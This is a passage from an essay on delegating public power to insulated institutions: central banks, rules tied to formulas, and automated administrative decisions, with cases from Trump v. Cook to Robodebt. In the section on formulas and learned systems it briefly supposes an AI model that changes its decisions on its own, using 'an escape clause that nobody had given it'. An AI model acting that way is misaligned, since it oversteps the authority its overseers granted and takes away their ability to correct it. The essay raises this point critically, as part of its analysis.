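In May 1997, days after winning an election, the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates. The finance minister still sets the inflation target, now 2%. A committee of nine votes on rates and publishes the votes. If inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, the governor must explain why in an open letter, as first happened in April 2007.

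The European Central Bank has more freedom. Its treaty makes price stability the main goal, but the bank itself defined that as 2% inflation. The treaty also forbids it to take instructions from any government.

The table ranks these banks and the Fed from the easiest power to recover to the hardest.

| Central bank | Who sets the goal | How elected politicians can take control |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, under the 1989 act | Minister and governor together | Override it for up to a year, or repeal the act in a single-chamber parliament |
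| Bank of England | Finance minister | Direct it for up to three months in extreme circumstances, with Parliament's approval within 28 days, or repeal the act |
| Federal Reserve | Congress names employment and prices; the Fed chose 2% | Pass a law that the president signs, or find 290 representatives and 67 senators to override him |
| European Central Bank | Treaty names price stability; the ECB chose 2% | Amend the treaty, which all 27 member states must ratify |

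The retrieval problem is unusual at the Fed because the president would probably sign a law removing the governors' protection from dismissal, since it would increase his power. The Fed's independence therefore depends largely on Congress refusing to pass such a law. Congress has some reason to refuse, because the president, not Congress, would gain control of interest rates.

Each euro member state has come close to abdicating its power over the currency, since its parliament cannot on its own change the ECB's goal or dismiss the bank's president. National courts can still challenge the ECB's decisions. In May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court objected that the ECB had not shown it had weighed the side effects of its bond purchases. The dispute ended after the German parliament received documents explaining the decision and found them satisfactory, but this gave Germany no vote on the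 policy.

### Tucker's tests

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may give power to officials whom elected politicians cannot easily direct or dismiss. In his view, it should do so only if:

- it can state the goal clearly enough to check the results;
- the public's preferences about that goal are fairly settled;
- politicians would struggle to keep their own promises, so insulating the decision would help;
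- the agency's tools are likely to work, and outside experts can judge how it uses them;
- the agency will not have to make major choices about values or about who gains and who loses;
- the legislature is able to oversee it.

He adds that the officials should be able to earn public esteem by sticking to their task, which gives them a reason not to abuse their freedom. The agency should also publish the principles that guide its choices, and the legislature should settle in advance what happens if the agency reaches the limits of its powers in a crisis.

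On these tests, expertise does not justify insulation by itself, since a minister who lacks it can hire advisers and still make the decision.

Setting interest rates passes most of these tests, but the one about gains and losses is difficult. Every rise in rates takes money from some borrowers and gives it to some savers, so the result depends on which choices count as major. The large bond purchases after 2008 were harder to defend because they raised the price of assets that richer people mostly own. Tucker worried about how much power central banks had accumulated by then. A central bank may deserve its freedom to set interest rates but have a weak claim to the same freedom in its other work.

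### Slaughter and Cook

In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed him to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices ruled for the president. Roberts reasoned that such officials exercise the president's power rather than their own, so he must be free to dismiss them. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection from dismissal. This surprised few lawyers, since the Court had already issued emergency orders letting Trump dismiss members of several other agencies (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

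The dissent pointed out that dozens of agencies had such protection. Roberts answered that Congress had also passed nearly 300 legislative vetoes before Chadha, and the Court had ruled against them anyway. As in Chadha, the Court struck down a limit that Congress had attached to a power but left the power in place. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but asked whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. The ruling makes power given to these agencies harder to recover, as Diedrich had expected.

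Roberts left the Fed out of that ruling and dealt with it the same day in *Cook*, which the Court decided five to four. In August 2025 Bill Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, publicly accused the Fed governor Lisa Cook of claiming two homes as her main residence to get cheaper mortgages. Less than half an hour later, Trump called for her to resign. Five days after that, he announced that he had fired her. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111-year history. Cook denies wrongdoing.

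Fed governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". The government argued that courts could not review the president's reasons, that any concern about a governor's conduct or competence was enough, and that courts could not keep a governor in office while she sued. Roberts rejected all three arguments because each would have let a president dismiss governors almost at will. He wrote that a governor who knew any past mistake could become a pretext for removing her would have that in mind when she voted.

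The Court ruled that Trump had to tell Cook the evidence and let her respond before he decided whether to remove her, and that a social media post demanding her resignation did not meet this requirement. It also set a "substantial threshold" for cause, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. It did not decide whether the mortgage allegations met that threshold.

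The government had not disputed that Congress could protect the governors, but the Court settled the question anyway. Roberts relied on history, noting that the first two national banks, chartered in 1791 and 1816, were also free from presidential control. Justice Thomas replied that those banks did not regulate anyone, and that the Fed's designers had modeled it on the German Reichsbank. Justice Barrett asked how history could support both a categorical rule in Slaughter and an exception in Cook. Justice Kagan had raised the same difficulty a year earlier, writing that the Fed's independence had the same constitutional basis as that of the other agencies, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025).

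The critics have a point about the history, because the early banks only loosely resemble the modern Fed. Time inconsistency better explains why interest rates might deserve special treatment, and Roberts partly relies on it when he says that governments often prefer short-term gains to long-term growth. But that argument would be hard to confine to one institution, since politicians may also be tempted to neglect pollution or bank safety.

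The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*. The Court warned that Congress might not be able to give the Fed new regulatory powers that have little connection to monetary policy. Congress could still define "cause" more precisely or abolish the for-cause protection.

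The ruling did not end the dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump moves ahead with effort to fire Fed governor* (2026) cites a footnote in which Roberts wrote that nothing prevented the president from "trying again". On 5 August the White House wrote to Cook that Trump was considering her removal and gave her until 26 August to respond. The letter, quoted in CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* (2026), argues that the allegations bear on her honesty in financial matters and therefore on her duties. The law can delay a president who wants to control the bank, but he can keep trying, which is the weakness McCallum identified.

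### What an AI recipient could match

Central bank independence is easier to defend than most of the other delegations because the goal is narrow and anyone can compare inflation with the target. The bank publishes its reasons, named officials answer for its decisions, and in most countries the legislature can repeal the arrangement. An AI system could meet some of these conditions, depending on its task.

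An AI system could work towards a measurable goal. A legislature could give it the inflation target and judge it by the same published figures as a human committee. The legislature would also have to specify how much unemployment to accept to reach the target, which is the weight λ in the model. If the system chose that weight, it would control much of the goal as well as the instrument. The disability agency's AI model would be harder to judge, because no single published number could show whether it had decided claims correctly.

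An AI system could also publish reasons for every decision, at greater length than any committee. Those reasons would be useful only if they described what had produced the decision. Outside economists can check a central bank's reasons against public data, but few outsiders could check an AI system's reasons for a decision based on a claimant's private medical file.

The AI system could not replace a named official. Cook can defend her votes in public, and a governor who fails can lose a reputation that took decades to build. An AI system has no career to protect, so Tucker's point about esteem would have to apply to the people who chose and supervised it.

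Repealing a delegation to an AI would be legally as easy as repealing one to a human. In practice, the power to set interest rates would be much easier to take back than the power to decide the disability agency's claims, because the Bank of England makes only about eight rate decisions a year and many people outside it could make them. British ministers set interest rates themselves until 1997.

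An AI system could closely match Rogoff's banker, because its owners could set how much weight it gives to controlling inflation and the threat of dismissal would not affect it. But whoever could change its instructions would control interest rates without having to dismiss anyone or hold a hearing. Preventing all changes would keep a president from interfering, but the legislature would then be unable to correct a mistake.

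Most reasons for giving decisions to AI, such as lower cost or greater accuracy, have nothing to do with keeping promises. An agency can get those benefits while keeping the power easy to take back, so the case for independent central banks doesn't justify making delegation to AI hard to reverse.

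## Gold standard, currency boards and fiscal rules: decisions bound to a formula

A government that wants low inflation but doubts that any central banker will deliver it can bind monetary policy to a formula. Someone still has to apply the formula, but in principle anyone who does gets the same answer, so a president gains nothing by replacing the person in charge. This is probably the older arrangement closest to giving a decision to a machine.

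Under the gold standard, a central bank promised to exchange its notes for gold at a fixed price, so its gold reserves limited how much money it could issue. Under a currency board, the issuer must back every unit of its money with foreign currency at a fixed rate, for example one dollar for each peso. A fiscal rule caps how much a government can spend beyond its revenue.

### Gold and its wartime escape clause

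The economic historian Bordo calls the fixed price of gold the essence of the gold standard. In the textbook account, a country that imported more than it exported paid the difference in gold. With less gold, its central bank had to reduce the money supply. Prices then fell without any official having to decide that they should. Foreigners bought more of the country's goods, and gold flowed back.

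Finn Kydland, who had helped to describe time inconsistency, later studied gold as a remedy for it in *The Gold Standard As A Rule*. Bordo and Kydland (1992) argue that the gold standard had an escape clause, a stated condition under which a government may suspend a binding rule. In a war, a government could stop exchanging notes for gold, on the understanding that it would resume at the old price afterwards. Britain suspended the exchange in 1797, during its war with France, and resumed it at the old price in 1821. People who expected the exchange to resume at that price had less reason to refuse paper money during the war.

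War works well as the trigger for an escape clause because it is hard to fake and everyone can see when it is over. The public could also judge whether the government had kept its word simply by checking if it had restored the old gold price. *The Suspension of the Gold Standard as Sustainable* counts 38 suspensions, of which 24 ended without a devaluation. That is a decent record for a promise no one could enforce, though governments broke it more than a third of the time. Bordo and Kydland base their case mainly on England and, to a lesser extent, the United States, and accept that other countries often treated the rule more as a goal.

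During the Great Depression, central banks that were losing gold had to keep credit tight while factories closed. Britain left the gold standard in September 1931, and France stayed on it until 1936.

Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, compared ten western European countries between 1929 and 1935. They left out the United States because they thought the Depression had largely started there. The line that best fits their data is:

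industrial production in 1935 = 153.9 − 0.69 × gold value of the currency in 1935

Currency value and production are both percentages of their 1929 levels. A country that had kept its old gold price has a currency value of 100, for which the line gives production of 85, or 15% below 1929. Britain's currency had lost 41% of its gold value, for which the line gives production of 113. Devaluation made exports cheaper, reduced wages relative to prices, and let central banks lower interest rates.

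The sample has only ten countries, and some fit the line badly. Belgium devalued only in 1935, and Germany used exchange controls that worked much like a devaluation. Recovery might have caused devaluation rather than the reverse, but Eichengreen and Sachs found that devaluation came first in every case. Some of the gain came at other countries' expense, since gold flowed to those that devalued. Eichengreen and Sachs think every country could have gained if more had devalued together and expanded their money supplies.

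One explanation for countries' loyalty to gold goes back to the 1920s. France had a series of currency crises between 1922 and 1926, and its public and politicians would not consider devaluation before 1936. Bad experience with discretion had made the French keep the rule even after it began to hurt them.

The gold standard also did not remove discretion from economic policy. *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression* (Eichengreen and Irwin, 2009) found that countries that stayed on gold used tariffs, import quotas and exchange controls more than those that left. Governments that could not devalue their currency restricted imports instead.

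### Argentina's convertibility law

In February 1991 prices in Argentina were rising by 27% a month. On 27 March its Congress passed the Convertibility Law, which fixed the currency at 10,000 australes to the dollar, or one new peso from January 1992. In principle, the central bank had to hold enough foreign currency to back all the money it created. This rule was slightly looser than a classic currency board's, because the bank could count some of the government's own dollar debt as backing. To keep past inflation from causing more, the law also banned contracts that adjusted peso payments for rising prices.

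The peg worked very well at first. Monthly inflation was down to 2.8% by May, and the economy grew by nearly 6% a year on average between 1991 and 1998. The peg also survived the panic that followed Mexico's currency crisis in 1995. In October 1998 the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, called Argentina's recent experience "exemplary". The IMF Independent Evaluation Office quotes the remark in its 2004 evaluation of the Fund's role in the crisis that followed.

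By then Russia had defaulted and lenders were withdrawing from emerging markets. The dollar rose, and Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, devalued early in 1999, so Argentine goods became expensive abroad. Because its currency was tied to the dollar, Argentina could not let it fall and had to wait for wages and prices to fall instead. They fell too slowly, with prices dropping by less than 2% a year. Unions negotiated wages for whole industries at once, which made cuts harder. The United States took only about 15% of Argentina's trade, so the peg often moved the currency the wrong way for Argentine exporters.

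The formula also constrained the government less than it seemed to. It stopped the government from printing money to pay for its deficits, but not from borrowing. Public debt rose from 38% of GDP in 1997 to 62% in 2001.

Meanwhile, leaving had become very expensive. The IMF's *Lessons from the Crisis in Argentina* (2003) reports that by the late 1990s more than half of the banks' assets and liabilities and 90% of the public debt were in foreign currency, mostly dollars. At the legal rate of one peso per dollar, a firm that earned pesos needed 100,000 of them to repay a $100,000 debt. If the peso fell to 3.4 per dollar, the firm would need 340,000. Regulators had not limited this risk, because they assumed that a peso would always be worth a dollar.

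The currency board may not have caused all this dollar borrowing. IMF staff compared 88 countries and found that the share of bank deposits in foreign currency was about 12 percentage points lower in those with fixed exchange rates than in those with floating rates. In Argentina, however, the share rose during the 1990s. Savers may have preferred dollars because they doubted the peg, and borrowers because they expected a rescue if it broke. Whatever the cause, every new dollar contract made the peg more expensive to leave.

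IMF staff think Argentina should have left its currency peg during a calm period, either between 1992 and early 1994 or between 1996 and early 1997. But the economy was doing well in those years, and any talk of leaving met fierce resistance. Even in the 1999 election, with the country in recession, the main opposition party promised to keep the peg.

In 2001 Argentina's ministers tried to get the effects of a devaluation without devaluing. They paid exporters a subsidy and charged importers a duty, both calculated as if the peso were pegged half to the dollar and half to the euro. A new law also required across-the-board spending cuts whenever a deficit was expected. Neither measure restored confidence. In December the government restricted bank withdrawals, the president resigned, and the country defaulted on part of its debt. It abandoned the peg in January 2002. The economy shrank by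 11% that year, unemployment passed 20%, and the peso ended the year at 3.4 to the dollar. The government converted many dollar loans at one peso to the dollar but dollar deposits at 1.4, leaving the banks to cover the difference.

Economists disagree about how much of this to blame on the formula. Some mainly blame government overspending, and others the fixed exchange rate or the sudden loss of foreign lending. The Evaluation Office blames the combination of a rigid peg and weak budgets, and thinks a government that had run surpluses in the 1990s could have borrowed to get through the recession. That seems fair, but it means the rule was safe only for a government that controlled its budget better than the one that had needed the rule.

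Hong Kong has had a currency board since October 1983, at about 7.8 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar, and the same run of crises hit it hard. From late 1998 its prices fell for more than five years, and unemployment passed 8% in 2003. The peg held largely because wages and rents could fall, the government had big savings instead of big debts, and its leader did not have to win a general election. The authorities also went beyond the currency board's formula in August 1998, when they spent about HK$118 billion on shares to defeat speculators who were betting against the currency and the stock market together.

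### Automatic budget cuts in the United States

In December 1985 Congress tried to force itself to balance the budget. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, named after its three Senate sponsors, set a maximum deficit for each year that shrank to zero by 1991. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) sets out how the automatic cuts would work:

1. The president's budget office and Congress's budget office each estimated the next year's deficit.
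2. If the deficit was over the maximum by more than a set margin, each office calculated the cuts needed in every programme. Half had to come from defence and half from other spending, with some programmes exempt.
3. The comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit agency, reviewed their joint report and sent his own to the president.
4. The president had to order exactly the cuts in the comptroller general's report.
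5. The cuts took effect unless Congress first passed a law that reduced spending in some other way.

Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the act, sued within hours of its signing. A union of government employees also sued, because the act had suspended a benefit increase for some of its members.

The act's defenders argued that the comptroller general's work was mechanical, so he was not executing the law in any meaningful sense. Chief Justice Burger disagreed, because the comptroller general had to judge the facts that determined the size of the cuts and interpret the act to work out which calculations it required. The comptroller general also had to explain any differences between his figures and those of the two budget offices, which would make little sense if there were only one right answer. Burger concluded that this was executive work, and that Congress could not give it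 to an official whom it could dismiss for causes such as inefficiency.

Five justices took this view. Two others reached the same result because they thought the comptroller general was Congress's agent and was making policy for the nation, which Congress may do only by passing a law. All seven treated the formula as leaving him something to decide. The majority did not rule on whether Congress had delegated too much. The lower court had rejected that objection because it found a sufficient intelligible principle in the act.

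Congress had expected a challenge and written a fallback into the act. The budget offices' report would go to a special committee, and Congress would vote on the cuts without amendments. Cuts that took effect under the act's main procedure unless Congress prevented them would, under the fallback, need a vote of Congress and the president's signature.

In 1987 Congress restored the automatic cuts by giving the final calculation to the president's budget office. The House had originally insisted on the comptroller general because it suspected the budget office of favouring the president. Members evidently thought it mattered who applied the formula. Congress also relaxed the targets that year, as the table shows in billions of dollars.

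| Budget year | Maximum deficit, 1985 act | Maximum deficit, 1987 act | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

A recession and the rescue of failed savings banks explain part of the overshoot in the last two years. But the act tested only the forecast deficit, so an optimistic forecast could avoid the cuts, and nobody had to make up the difference if it proved wrong. Congress also moved military paydays by a day or so, which shifted the cost into another budget year without saving anything. In 1990 it replaced the fixed deficit targets with limits on spending and new tax cuts.

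### Germany's debt brake

Germany wrote a stricter rule, the debt brake, into its constitution in 2009. It limits the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35% of GDP, and originally barred the states from running any structural deficit. The structural deficit excludes the effect of the business cycle, so the government may borrow more in a recession than in a boom.

To remove that effect, economists have to estimate how much the economy would produce in normal times, which nobody can observe. Suppose GDP is €4,000 billion, so the basic limit is €14 billion, and each euro of lost output costs the federal budget 20 cents. If the economists raise their estimate of normal output by 1%, the economy appears to be €40 billion further below normal, and the government may borrow another €8 billion even though the economy hasn't changed.

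The debt brake has an escape clause for natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are beyond the state's control and seriously harm its finances. A majority of all Bundestag members must invoke it and adopt a plan to repay the extra debt. The Bundestag did so for 2020, 2021 and 2022 because of the pandemic and then the energy crisis.

Germany's new coalition moved €60 billion of unused borrowing, approved for the pandemic in 2021, to a climate fund for use in later years. On 15 November 2023 the Constitutional Court declared this void because the government had not adequately explained how the climate spending would help overcome the pandemic. The court also ruled that emergency borrowing had to take place in the year of the emergency, and parliament had approved the transfer after that year had ended. The Bundestag then declared an emergency for 2023, with only weeks of the year left.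 The coalition broke up a year later in a dispute over the next budget.

The ruling shows that a court can enforce the limits of an escape clause if the clause requires a link between the emergency and the spending. But Germany now wanted far more defence spending than the rule's drafters had foreseen in 2009, and the ruling could not solve that larger problem. Russia's war in Ukraine was no longer a sudden shock, and rearmament would take many years.

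On 18 March 2025 the Bundestag voted by 512 to 206 to exempt defence and some other security spending above 1% of GDP from Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing. The amendment also created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects outside the limit, and let the states together borrow up to 0.35% of GDP. The parties behind it passed it in the outgoing Bundestag, although voters had elected a new one in February. In the new one, the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens would have been seven votes short of the required two-thirds. The Constitutional Court refused to stop the session.

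That was lawful but somewhat undignified, and it suggests that a constitutional formula may not outlast a change in political demand. The new exemptions also raised questions of definition. The fund is supposed to pay for additional investment, but the law treats its projects as additional if about 10% of the ordinary budget goes to investment. In late 2025 the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government, warned that much of the money was likely to replace existing spending. By then the government had appointed a commission to propose a more lasting reform.

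Both countries had deliberately made their rules hard to abandon. Germany got out of its formula with much less economic damage than Argentina, mainly because fewer private contracts relied on the rule staying in force. Interest rates on German bonds jumped in the week the parties announced the plan, but no household had a mortgage that would triple if the deficit rule changed.

### Formulas and learned systems

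The disability agency from the earlier examples could decide claims by formula. It might give a claimant eight points if she cannot walk 50 metres and four if she needs help with cooking, and pay her if she scores at least twelve. She could check the result herself, and a court could see exactly which number led the agency to refuse her claim. A formula also has no goals of its own, so nobody has to check it for hidden ones.

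An AI model that has learned from past claims offers neither assurance. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers fixed in training, and its developers cannot simply read its reasons from them. They can test it on many cases, but testing gives weaker evidence than reading the rule. Whether such a system has anything like aims of its own is a harder question, which does not arise with a points table.

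The formula does worse when its assumptions stop being true. If a new illness leaves people able to walk 50 metres one day and bedridden the next, the points table will keep rejecting them until someone amends it, just as the one-to-one peg continued after Brazil's devaluation. A learned model might detect that these claims differ from its training data, but it could also miss this, because it learned from decisions made before the illness existed. If it adjusted its decisions by itself, it would be using an escape clause that nobody had given it. The agency could get much of the benefit by having the model flag unusual claims for officials to decide.

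With a formula, outsiders know roughly where to look for hidden choices. Opponents of an American budget could attack the deficit forecast, and German economists can argue about normal output. In the points table, the hidden choice would be deciding what counts as needing help with cooking. A learned model also has inputs like these, but its developers make further choices when they select training cases and define a good decision. The model may then interpret the same unclear term differently from one claim to the next.

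Either system could become harder to abandon over time, as happened in Argentina. Claimants would plan their lives around the payments, and other agencies might start using the results. But a clerk who can apply one points table can learn another in a week, whereas an agency that drops its model needs a replacement model or experienced assessors. A points table also stays the same until someone with authority changes it. Germany needed two-thirds of both chambers to alter its debt brake, but a vendor could update the agency's model overnight, which might change the outcome of thousands of claims without any vote.

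## Execution and discretion: what officials may leave to a machine

A clerk who adds up a claimant's points is carrying out a decision made by the people who wrote the points table. Administrative law calls this a ministerial act because, given the facts, the official has only one lawful option. A discretionary act leaves a choice between lawful outcomes, as when a council decides whether to let a pub stay open until two in the morning. In Marbury v. Madison (1803), the US Supreme Court used the distinction to explain when a court may give orders to the executive. Judges can compel a ministerial act because doing so does not require them to replace the official's judgement with their own.

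The distinction suggests that machines should execute decisions but not make choices. Germany has written almost exactly that rule into law. The rule is hard to apply, though, because officials usually have to establish facts and interpret vague words before they have anything to execute.

### Passing a power further down

In Britain, normally only the body that holds a discretionary power may use it (Fegan, 2020, *The Carltona principle and the Supreme Court judgment in R v Adams*). Ministers could not work under this rule, which is expressed in the old maxim that a delegate may not delegate. In Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works (1943), a company argued that a wartime order to requisition its factory was invalid because no commissioner had made it personally. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because ministers had too many functions to attend to each one themselves. Under the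 Carltona principle, a responsible official's decision counts as the minister's own, and the minister answers for it to Parliament.

Some decisions are too serious for a minister to delegate. In 1973 a junior minister signed the order that interned Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial. In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the detention was unlawful because the Secretary of State had to consider the case personally. According to the UKSC Blog, the court relied on the wording of the legislation and on how "momentous" the decision was. Administrative Law Matters' *Escape from Carltona* (2020) interprets the judgment as casting doubt on the wider Carltona principle, which lets officials exercise a minister's powers.

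It is also doubtful whether the principle covers computers, since a computer is not an official and cannot answer to a minister. Illingworth (2020) argues that government use of AI could make the principle irrelevant. Parliament dealt with this doubt for welfare benefits in the Social Security Act 1998, which lets a computer make decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. But an officer can be responsible for a computer's operation without understanding any of its decisions.

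When an agency delegates a decision, American courts ask whether the recipient is part of the agency. The leading case is *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), decided by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. Congress had told the FCC to decide which parts of their networks the established telephone companies had to share with new competitors. The FCC thought local markets differed too much for a single national answer, so it let state regulators make many of these decisions.

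The court struck this down. It held that an agency may delegate decisions to its own subordinates unless Congress meant otherwise, but may delegate them to outsiders, whether private companies or state governments, only if Congress has authorised it. The court reasoned that an agency clearly remains responsible for its subordinates, while the public may not know whom to blame for an outsider's decision. An outsider may also pursue different goals, which the court called "policy drift". In *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, Stephenson (2023) recalls that the earlier law looked like "a confusing mess" to him when he was a young law clerk.

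Outsiders may still gather facts for an agency or advise it. The agency can also require their approval before giving its own, as when a driver needs a town's permit to get a federal permit to drive on the beach. But it must make the final decision itself and may not "rubber-stamp" theirs. The FCC had offered to hear complaints about the state regulators' decisions, but the court did not count this as real oversight because the FCC did not promise when it would respond, or even that it would.

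A purchased AI model is not a subordinate, but it is not quite an outside body either. If the vendor controls it, both of the court's worries apply. If the agency runs it, the agency is clearly responsible, but the model may still serve goals other than those of Congress. Agencies will probably describe their models as advisers, which would make the ban on rubber-stamping the main limit. That ban looks stricter than the constitutional test in Consumers' Research, which does not consider how freely the agency gives its approval. Someone who objects to a model's role may therefore have a stronger argument under the statute than under the constitutional limits on private delegation.

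### Germany's section 35a

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue a binding decision in an individual case entirely by machine, provided that another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". A margin of appreciation is the freedom to judge whether the facts fit a vague legal concept, with only limited review by the courts. An examiner marking an essay, for example, has this freedom.

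Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, explain that the section is partly a warning to lawmakers, and that it lets them, rather than the authorities, choose suitable procedures. The few examples so far include notices for the broadcasting fee and vehicle registration. Scholars also cite traffic lights, whose signals count as orders under German law to the people facing them.

The separate codes for tax and welfare are more flexible and allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Tax offices can use software to pick out unusual returns for manual checking, and staff also check some at random. A taxpayer can ask for a human by filling in a special section of the return.

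In all of these fields, lawyers have to decide what counts as discretion, and a decision can be non-discretionary in law but still require a lot of judgement. Some German laws, for example, depend on whether there is a "prevailing public interest". Legally, this question has one right answer, and a court can fully review the official's decision, so the official has no discretion. But no points table could produce that answer. Some scholars would keep such decisions away from machines, although Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that the history of section 35a does not support reading it as excluding them.

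The section also has weak sanctions. If an authority automates a decision without permission, the decision is unlawful but usually not void, and a court may disregard the breach as an error of form. If the decision required discretion, however, it may be void.

The largest gap is that section 35a covers only full automation. German law does little to restrict a model that recommends decisions for an official to sign, even in hard cases, although it is strict about a machine that sends out fee notices on its own. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may stop using their discretion and accept the recommendations uncritically.

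Governments are now loosening even the strict part. Bavaria's digital law of 2022 does not ban automating discretion, but requires regular checks of the algorithms and access to advice from a person. The trade association Bitkom reports that the German government's modernisation agenda includes a legal basis for fully automated decisions. The government aims to put a bill developing the Administrative Procedure Act to the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026 (Bundesregierung, 2026), and that bill would be an obvious place for such a change. A draft law published by the Austrian Parliament would also allow fully automated written decisions, mainly for efficiency.

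### A letter that nobody read

In late 2014 an Australian taxpayer, Joseph Pintarich, owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. After speaking to him, an official typed details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that the official did not read before it went out. The letter said the tax office had agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this "payout figure" included interest. Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank, which had seen the letter, and paid on time. The tax office later said it had issued the letter in error, and it cancelled only part of the interest.

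In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the tax office's letter, read naturally, meant that the payment it described would settle Pintarich's whole debt. Two of them still ruled for the tax office, because they held that a decision to cancel interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of it. The official had decided only to give Pintarich more time to pay, and wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel so much interest. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a situation was unlikely to arise often.

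The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought such cases would become common. He wrote that the usual idea of a decision, in which a person thinks and then acts, was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the official was doing his normal job and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. Otherwise, he argued, an agency could disown a letter by claiming that its officer had been thinking something else. The High Court refused to hear an appeal, as Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* notes.

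Kerr seems to have had the better argument for a government that sends millions of letters. The majority's test protects an agency from its own software but harms people who rely on what the software sends them. It would also make full automation very awkward, because if nobody had thought about a case, a claimant might have no decision to enforce or appeal. Legislatures can avoid this by declaring that a program's output counts as the agency's decision. Kerr cited an Australian law on business names that does so. Such a law settles who is bound by the output, but it doesn't mean that anyone has thought about the case.

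### When a score is the decision

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), takes the opposite approach. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions apply when a contract requires such a decision, when the person explicitly consents, or when a law permits it with suitable safeguards.

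Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company could easily avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposed. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 by leaving the refusal to the bank, and the bank could not have explained how SCHUFA had reached the score.

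Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report a sensible criticism of this ruling. The question used to be whether a human had taken part in the decision, but a claimant now has to show how much influence the human had, which may be difficult to prove. A bank employee who rejects every applicant with a low score might truthfully say that she considered each file. Still, a test that is hard to apply is probably better than one that any signature can satisfy. By the ruling's reasoning, the disability agency's AI model could be deciding claims even though officials approve its recommendations, although SCHUFA did not concern a public authority.

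In 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a decision. A company can't meet this requirement by handing over a complicated formula.

Lawmakers have since moved towards allowing more automation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to say when automated decisions are allowed, and to clarify that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could make it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 went further and permits most significant automated decisions. People must be able to contest these decisions and obtain human intervention, and tighter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so British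 courts will face much the same problem of proof as European ones after SCHUFA.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did great harm without any AI and, on paper, without any discretion. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office knew only what employers had paid over the year or part of it. Officials had long compared welfare and tax records and investigated the most suspicious mismatches, about 20,000 a year, often by asking employers for payslips.

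From 2016 the government automated most of this work, and at its height the system started about 20,000 cases a week. The government asked people to explain a mismatch online, sometimes with payslips more than five years old. If they did not reply, or could not find the payslips, the system divided their annual income evenly across the year and used the result as their actual fortnightly earnings.

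Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, for a total of A$26,000, and then lost her job. From January to June she earned nothing and received a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. Averaging her earnings over the year gives an income of A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, which would reduce her benefit to A$50. The system would therefore calculate an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights she received the benefit and issue a notice for A$5,850, although she owed nothing.

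The arithmetic was correct and required no choice, but the government wrongly assumed that an average could prove what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. An official with the student's payslips would have seen immediately that it could not. When the government removed the official, it also shifted the burden of proof to people accused of owing money, who had to disprove debts that nobody had established.

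In November 2019 the government conceded in court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had claimed in this way from Deanna Amato, a council worker. Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded that money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid another A$112 million under the settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

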